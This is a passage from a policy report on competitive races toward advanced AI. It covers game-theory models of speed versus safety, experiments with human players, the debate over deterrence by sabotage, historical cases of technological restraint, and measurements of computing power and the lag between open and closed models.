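Adding teams raises the danger because a team suffers from its own poor precautions only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, but edging ahead is just as valuable.

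Information raises the danger because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, the second team can overtake it only by accepting a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. This is worthwhile unless the leader's own level is 0.3 or lower, so the leader lowers its level to 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would let it cut that risk to 40%.

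Both results have exceptions. When ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win. When ability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's abilities than if they know only their own. The model also leaves out teams so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

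*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. More firms again make the race more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether it competed or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

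Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Restricting computing power in a market with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

### Rivals who can respond

In these models, each team decides once and cannot react to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms could go. Whenever the leading firm's AI is more capable than safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

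The outcome depends on the size of that risk. Suppose that racing at full speed makes a firm's own profits grow at 40% a year and its rival's shrink at 20%, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If getting ahead of safety carries a constant yearly risk, the model gives these results:

- Below 10% a year, lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm gains by racing.
- Between 10% and 20%, the firms may both race or both keep pace with safety, as in a stag hunt.
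- Above 20%, a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival did not.

These invented growth rates show how much danger profit-seeking firms might accept. The thresholds are high partly because the firms count only their own lost profits, not everyone else's losses. Faster safety research lowers the thresholds, which would be 5% and 10% if safety advanced at three-quarters of the firms' top speed. Funding safety research could therefore help firms restrain one another as well as make their AI safer.

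Restraint is also easier to sustain if it starts early. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader in this model keeps racing, because by waiting it would lose years of growth while its existing systems remained dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues. The findings differ because of whether teams can respond to each other. If teams choose only once, they can use information about their rivals to decide when to cut corners. If they can react, the same information helps them catch a cheat before it has built a large lead, and the threat of a renewed race discourages cheating. When the risk lies between the two thresholds, mutual restraint survives only if firms reveal new models soon enough after developing them. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out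 that racing encourages secrecy, so a race can destroy the openness needed to end it.

The threat of retaliation also needs time to work. Abraham and colleagues study a repeated game in which AGI might arrive in any round and end the competition. Countries can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever after any breach, provided that careful development brings large enough benefits in the meantime. A country that cheats faces many rounds of punishment if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but if AGI is close, the cheater may win before any punishment begins, which makes a prisoner's dilemma harder to escape.

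*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, indifference to harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement among all developers could end the contest, but even if they fully trusted one another, they would still have a reason to hurry because each would have too little incentive to consider harm to the public.

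### Why partial slowdowns are hard

A leader that slows down uses up its lead unless its rivals slow down too. According to UChicago News, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors, competitors should respond to a credible commitment to caution by becoming more cautious. But a rival can also treat the leader's caution as a chance to overtake.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when it makes sense for two states to race or hold back. In their model, a racing state has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a cautious one has none. If the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, the outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. In one of their main cases, the formulas imply that both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above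 about 8.9 times, each holds back whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, each holds back only if it expects the other to, which the paper calls the world of Trust.

Unequal states can end up in a world that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both took the same approach. The leader should then be cautious even if its rival races, but the rival should race because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

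Even this one-sided slowdown cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because the cautious leader still usually wins. That benefit depends on the model's definition of a moratorium. A state that adopts one keeps developing AI with maximum precautions, so the moratorium is closer to a slowdown than a halt. If the leader stopped development and the reckless rival won, the risk would return to 15%.

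Restraint also depends on what each side believes. In the worked example with a disaster worth −1, suppose racing carries a 40% risk but one developer thinks it is 15%. That developer will race whatever its rival does. The other, who knows the true risk, expects −0.4 from holding back and −0.1 from racing, so it races too. Both will also race if each correctly puts the risk at 40% but thinks the other puts it at 15%. Evidence of danger therefore does more good if rivals accept it together than if one of them learns it in secret.

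### Experiments with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They paired participants online as competing companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

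From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or both split the prize if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

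In the 90% group, two players who always played safe could expect about 59 points each, while two who never did could expect about 7. Yet the experiment's planned comparison found no significant difference in unsafe play between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that, overall, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. With its standard settings, an evolutionary model of the same game predicts that unsafe play falls from 98% in the 60% group to 2% in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume much noisier decisions to make the model fit.

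In further analysis, the rival's last move mattered most. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play, but the effect was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical models, and only barely (*p* = 0.048, compared with 0.113 in the other). Neither analysis was part of the original plan.

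The experiment did not vary the amount of competition or let players agree to slow down, and a setback hurt only the winner. Its results support the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, but do not show how people behave when a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

AI models are a poor substitute for people as players in such games. When Pham and colleagues ran the same game with AI models, the models' rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83%. In a test of comprehension, one small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

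### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither trust nor a treaty restrains a rival, a state might threaten to wreck the rival's AI projects. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that superpowers were already close to what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutually assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others would expect them to disable its project first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

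In the worked example, sabotage makes racing less rewarding. At a 20% risk of disaster, racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.6, and mutual restraint is worth 0.425. If a sabotaged project is worth 0 to its owner, a 30% chance of successful sabotage lowers the value of racing to 0.42, which makes restraint the better choice. This calculation leaves out the possibility that an attack starts a war.

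Critics doubt that states could make the threat work. *Refining MAIM*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim might be unable to identify its attacker or retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on whether rivals could see the projects they are supposed to deter. Unlike a missile launch, a decisive improvement in an algorithm might look like ordinary computing from outside, so a state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

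Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the aim should be to make those threats stable. The original proposal suggested agreeing in advance on how attacks would escalate, making data centres more transparent and building them away from cities. Their reply is a good answer to the objection that deterrence would introduce sabotage into a peaceful competition. It is a much weaker answer to the observability problem, because deterrence fails if a state can hide its project, and the proposed transparency would require much of the same inspection as a treaty.

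### Whether the race is a misperception

All these models assume there is a prize worth racing for. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the case for racing and question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the loser of a safe race still received 0.3 and the winner only 0.7, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 28.75% to about 16%. Leaders who overestimate the prize could therefore race at risks they would otherwise refuse.

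*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake even if winning would give a decisive advantage. The more power superintelligence gives its owner, the more reason a rival has to start a war to prevent its development, and the worse the consequences if the owner loses control of it. The paper concludes that states that put survival first are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and would do better to cooperate.

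Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, draws the opposite conclusion. He expects that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also realize that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently. Any agreement would then be unstable because it would be so easy to break out of. His argument is strongest if the risk of disaster is low or a country can hide its work until it wins. If the risk is high and cheating is visible, even a government that wants to dominate has a reason to hold back, because it can't dominate unless it survives.

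No one can observe the payoffs directly, and competitors' behaviour does not reveal them, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. If two governments are in a stag hunt but both believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof of that belief.

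## Historical cases of technologies held back

Vinge claimed that a ban on a technology only changes who gets it first. Six historical cases, five from biology and one from nuclear weapons, help test that claim.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a Stanford graduate student, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that the course's teacher was alarmed that escaped bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene, and urged Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the experiment. Mertz dropped it. Two years later, other researchers showed that *E. coli* could copy and use genes from other species, so many laboratories could soon attempt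 similar work.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". That description can only apply to open research, since nobody was inspecting secret laboratories.

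About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to continue the pause on recombinant DNA experiments. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* ended the pause for most experiments but required one of four levels of precautions, depending on the estimated danger. It still ruled out the riskiest work, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. The participants also realized they could engineer bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and expected this to make the research safer "by many orders of magnitude".

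The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

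The feared dangers never appeared. Berg and Singer (1995), two of the conference's organizers, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most such work no longer needed regulation. The pause lasted seven months and required little sacrifice. It does not show whether scientists would have held back for decades if the danger had been real.

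Commercial pressure appeared even during those seven months. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. One of them, Herbert Boyer, cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the resulting bacteria after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed the bacteria.

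### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, a decision Joy later used as his precedent for relinquishment. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It now has 188 member states but no verification system, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify.

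The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly expanding its own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet leaders wanted to use genetic engineering to create germs that would make better weapons than natural ones, and they set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, to do much of the work. The programme grew to include nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants, as well as five military facilities, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Western governments learned its full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

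The official documents are still secret, so Zilinskas infers the Soviet motives from interviews with former weapons scientists and from studies of Soviet military planning. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading biologists saw military funding as a way to modernize it. Soviet officers also had great faith in American technology. The general in charge of the programme probably told doubters that the United States had only pretended to stop and had moved its weapons research to companies and universities.

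If that is right, unilateral American restraint did not reassure the Soviets because they did not believe it was real. Inspections of American laboratories might have weakened the general's argument, and inspections of Soviet ones might have exposed the programme.

The scientists at Asilomar had agreed to discuss only accidents, and the chair of the opening session explicitly excluded military uses of gene splicing. They could therefore do nothing about the Soviet weapons scientists who were then setting out to engineer deadlier germs, including plague bacteria that common antibiotics could not kill.

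The violation may never have ended. The US State Department (2025) judged in its annual compliance report that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme, and that North Korea also has an offensive programme. Imperiale and Casadevall are more hopeful, because there is no documented case of a state attacking another with a biological agent since the treaty took effect. The treaty may have helped to discourage use, though fear of retaliation and the difficulty of controlling an epidemic are also good reasons not to start one. It clearly did not stop secret development. For superintelligence, preventing development matters more than discouraging use, because a superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as someone builds it, even if nobody means to use it as a weapon.

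### Nuclear weapons and nuclear tests

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

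*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, estimates that 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes were considered or begun, and that most were abandoned. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one reason. Some of these countries relied on American protection, and others faced high costs or pressure from allies. Compliance was also easier to verify than under the Biological Weapons Convention, because making bomb material takes large plants and scarce ingredients.

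Treaties and voluntary moratoriums have reduced nuclear testing but not ended it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. A later US-Soviet treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but it can take effect only if 44 named countries ratify it, and some have refused. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 countries have ratified the treaty, and the largest nuclear powers have observed voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017.

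Monitoring stations around the world can detect large underground explosions, but very small ones are harder to identify. The US State Department has concluded in past reports that Russia carried out tests involving a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction after renewing its moratorium in 1996, and it also has doubts about China. Lederer (2026) writes in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that both countries deny testing.

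The moratorium is now in doubt. In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests, and that the administration's later statements left unclear whether Trump meant explosive tests. Russia also threatened to resume testing.

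In *Experts*, a Defense News article (Losey 2025), experts said that full American nuclear tests would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more tests than any other country and can use the results in computer simulations, so a ban helps it keep its lead. This may be one reason the moratorium has lasted without a treaty in force. A freeze on AI would similarly appeal to the leading country, but its rivals would have more reason to object.

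### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries then banned using cloning to create babies, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys from fetal cells, so biology alone probably doesn't explain the lack of human clones.

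Grace considers human cloning and genetic modification valuable technologies that countries have barely pursued, even though they might gain a competitive advantage and have not explicitly coordinated to hold back. The incentive is weaker than this suggests because cloning often fails and can produce unhealthy animals, and a government hoping for more talented citizens would have to wait about twenty years for the first ones to grow up.

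Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the child can pass on to later generations. It became much easier after scientists developed the tool CRISPR in 2012, and in 2015 some of them called for a halt to its use in human reproduction. The article *Trust in Science* compares their approach with the campaign over recombinant DNA. In both cases, researchers talked informally, published an appeal in a journal and then held a conference. By 2018 the gene-editing effort had produced a strong norm but no worldwide system for enforcing it.

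In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

He Jiankui and a small team broke the norm against creating gene-edited babies, and the rest of the world found out only after the twins were born. The births did not set off a race to produce edited children, although American start-ups had begun raising money for research on embryo editing by 2025. The experiment put three children at risk, but a single breach involving superintelligence could kill everyone, so a norm that almost every scientist respects might not be enough.

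### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

In one type of gain-of-function research, virologists make germs more contagious or deadly to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011, two teams announced that they had modified a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year. In 2014, a series of accidents at American government laboratories raised new doubts about safety.

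In October 2014 the US government paused funding for research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected about twenty projects, though officials later exempted several of them. Meanwhile, the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board recommended new rules. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a federal panel began reviewing the most dangerous proposals before the government funded them.

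The pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years and produced a review process, but no safety technique comparable to the weakened bacteria of the 1970s. Because it applied only to federal money, laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue, and the policy provided no way to tell whether any did. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy.

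### Mirror life, 2024 onward

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. Mirror life would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Such bacteria could spread widely and cause lethal infections.

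The scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to support such work, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They thought nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least ten years. Some of them had worked toward making one. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her project after learning about the danger.

Of the six cases, the effort to hold back mirror life began earliest in the technology's development, before anyone could build a mirror cell or make a living from the work. It is too recent to show whether restraint will last. Mirror-image molecules are already useful on their own, and because the body breaks them down slowly, they could make good drugs. Researchers who want to keep that benefit must decide which steps toward a whole mirror cell are too dangerous to take.

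### Comparing the cases

| Case | Incentive to build | Who could build it | Could others see cheating? | Safety work | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High for scientists, with profits only starting to appear | Specialist laboratories, mostly with public funding | Sometimes, through colleagues and publications | Weakened bacteria and containment rules | Yes, for the seven months needed |
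| Biological weapons | Moderate for states with nuclear weapons | Any state with advanced microbiology | Rarely; defectors revealed the Soviet programme | Little | The treaty did, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Nuclear weapons and tests | Very high for weapons, lower for further tests | Dozens of states | Usually, except for very small tests | Inspections and monitoring stations | Partly; nine states have weapons, and the big powers' test moratorium is in doubt |
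| Cloning and gene editing | Low to moderate | Many laboratories for editing, fewer for cloning | Only if someone talked or published | Some research on editing errors | For cloning yes; for editing, one known breach |
| Gain-of-function research | High for a few scientists | A small number of virus laboratories | Yes for federal grants, poorly elsewhere | A risk study and a review panel | Three years |
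| Mirror life | Low so far | Nobody yet | Probably, while the work stays open | Studies of the danger | Too early to tell |

The incentive ratings are rough judgments, and they are hard to separate from the outcomes because strong disapproval can make a technology less attractive to build.

The recombinant DNA pause has the best safety record, but it also addressed the easiest problem. Biologists already knew how to weaken bacteria and could test whether the bacteria survived. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a superintelligence would remain under control.

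### What broader studies add

A handful of well-known cases may not be typical. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others.

Rick Korzekwa's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts, 2023) summarizes the project's findings on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere), nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The project estimated that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Safety oversight made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberate-infection trials might have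 brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner, but researchers ran none until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa thinks social norms were especially powerful when regulations backed them. Regulators also had a personal reason for caution, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. A few scientists can have a lot of influence early on, whether they hold a technology back or advance it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

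Two of these cases also show how restraint can get in the way of safety. Researchers need experiments to show that geoengineering is safe, but opponents object to the experiments because nobody has shown that it is. Building fewer nuclear plants also gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. Belrose similarly objected that a pause in AI could get in the way of making it safe.

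The greatest weakness of these examples, as Korzekwa acknowledges, is that the people who held back would not necessarily have received the benefits of going ahead. Cooling the planet could be worth trillions of dollars, but no company could collect that money. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they have a stronger incentive not to hold back.

Maas has collected many more examples, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and an early Soviet version of the internet. In a later note, he put the number of candidates at about 160, many of which needed further investigation. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than technologies that nobody built. When people remember an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked. Some governments gave up technologies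 because of cost or doubts about feasibility, but in a few cases the main reasons seem to have been risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

Many technologies failed for ordinary reasons, and it is easy to mistake them for cases of deliberate restraint. Maas suggests, for instance, that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but short range and heavy batteries may explain the decline just as well. He also lists mechanized sawmills, which the English left unused for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The sawmill case shows that valuable technologies can arrive late, but not that people can delay them on purpose.

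Secrecy creates a third bias. Until 1989 the Biological Weapons Convention looked much more successful than it was, and some bans that look successful today may also have secret violators.

### Does competition defeat every ban?

Vinge's claim is false if it means every ban fails. Human cloning has been technically plausible since the late 1990s, and no competitor has rushed to do it. Nuclear testing is a better counterexample because it has obvious military value. Apart from disputed small tests, the United States, Russia and China have not tested for about thirty years, although they compete intensely and could all resume.

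The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence for Vinge's claim. The United States gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union responded by secretly trying to build better ones. He Jiankui's experiment also supports the claim, on a smaller scale. The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses are less relevant to it, because their organizers never intended them to be permanent.

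Restraint lasted longest where competitors gave up little or where others could detect cheating. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Countries without a bomb could rely on a powerful ally. None of the six cases involved competitors giving up something they expected to bring both enormous profits and a decisive military advantage. Nuclear weapons came closest to offering that military advantage, but the United States built them during a war, partly because it feared Germany would do so first. The non-proliferation rules came later and only limited their spread.

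A ban that eventually fails can still delay a technology. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, 61 years after the United States did, and most countries have never built one. Even a third of that delay would be longer than most proposals for slowing AI call for. However, non-proliferation delayed countries that were behind the leader, while an AI slowdown meant to prevent an existential catastrophe would also have to delay the leader.

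### How AI differs

Maas notes that countries found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. Stopping was also easier when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Most of these conditions are weaker or absent for AI. Companies make money from each new model, and several of them compete to build the next one.

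AI also has many more uses than nuclear weapons or human cloning. A government can ban human cloning without affecting much else, but the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software, so rules would have to distinguish between uses of the same equipment. Korzekwa points out that inspectors would soon notice someone building a nuclear power plant, while a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine.

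Trained AI models are easy to copy, like germs and unlike bombs, so a breach is harder to reverse. Someone who steals a model can copy it in minutes and run it wherever there are enough suitable computers.

Scientists have less control over AI than they had over recombinant DNA. The people who asked for a pause in 1974 were among those doing the experiments, and one public agency funded most of the field. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 also work on the technology, but their employers and investors decide what to build, and the signatories asked governments for help.

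Hardware is the strongest reason to expect an AI slowdown to be easier to enforce than a ban on biological weapons. Only a few companies can make the specialized chips that frontier models need, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful systems need large, easily tracked facilities. If developers learn to build equally dangerous systems with much less hardware, the inspectors' task will be closer to finding a secret bioweapons laboratory.

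## Measurements of computing power and of catch-up after a pause

Chips and data centres are physical objects, so researchers can measure how fast computing power grows and estimate how much limiting it would slow AI development. The same figures help predict how quickly developers would catch up after a pause.

### What AI progress depends on

Developers train a frontier model by having specialized chips perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total, the training compute, is

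C = N × r × u × t

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the peak number of operations each can do per second, *u* is the share of that peak they reach in practice and *t* is the length of the run in seconds.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). If the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, it would perform about 7.6 × 10^27 operations. That is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025.

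Computing power is only part of what makes AI better, and a slowdown could restrain some of the other inputs much more easily than the rest.

| Input | How a slowdown could restrain it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limit production or sales | Chips already sold keep working |
| Training compute | Limit the size of training runs | The same chips also run existing models |
| Algorithms | Limit the large experiments that test new ideas | Ideas spread easily, and researchers can test many of them cheaply |
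| Data | Stop developers from training on a stronger model's answers | Data is easy to copy, and models can generate more |
| AI doing research | Limit the number of agents that work on AI research | It happens inside companies and looks like other computing |

Research done by AI may be the fastest-growing input to AI development. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. A limit on training runs would not affect this use, because the agents run on existing models.

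### Growth in chips and data centres

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips.

The total stock of chips has recently grown at almost the same rate as sales. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The capacity measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter more than raw arithmetic speed for running agents.

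The compute used to train the largest language models has grown faster than either, at about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers have therefore been using more of the world's chips for their largest training runs. They have room to continue because, as Epoch AI points out, the top laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power.

The largest data centre by power is New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. It can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts but has more computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

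China's sites are much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest. They identified its cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the chips could draw. From this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

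Horinger reached that size in August 2026, two years after a Google site in the United States did. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Colossus 2 should pass 1.8 million H100-equivalents one year earlier. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity.

### Models are closer together than hardware

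Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. Many of the best are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the numerical weights and anyone with enough chips can run them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

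Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and finds open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The gap was shrinking on that measure because open models were improving faster. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking and related skills. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

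Models therefore lag by three to nine months, although hardware lags by two years or more. Distillation and the spread of published methods probably explain some of the difference. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, since, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. Limits on a country's hardware seem to hold back its models much less than one would expect from the chip figures.

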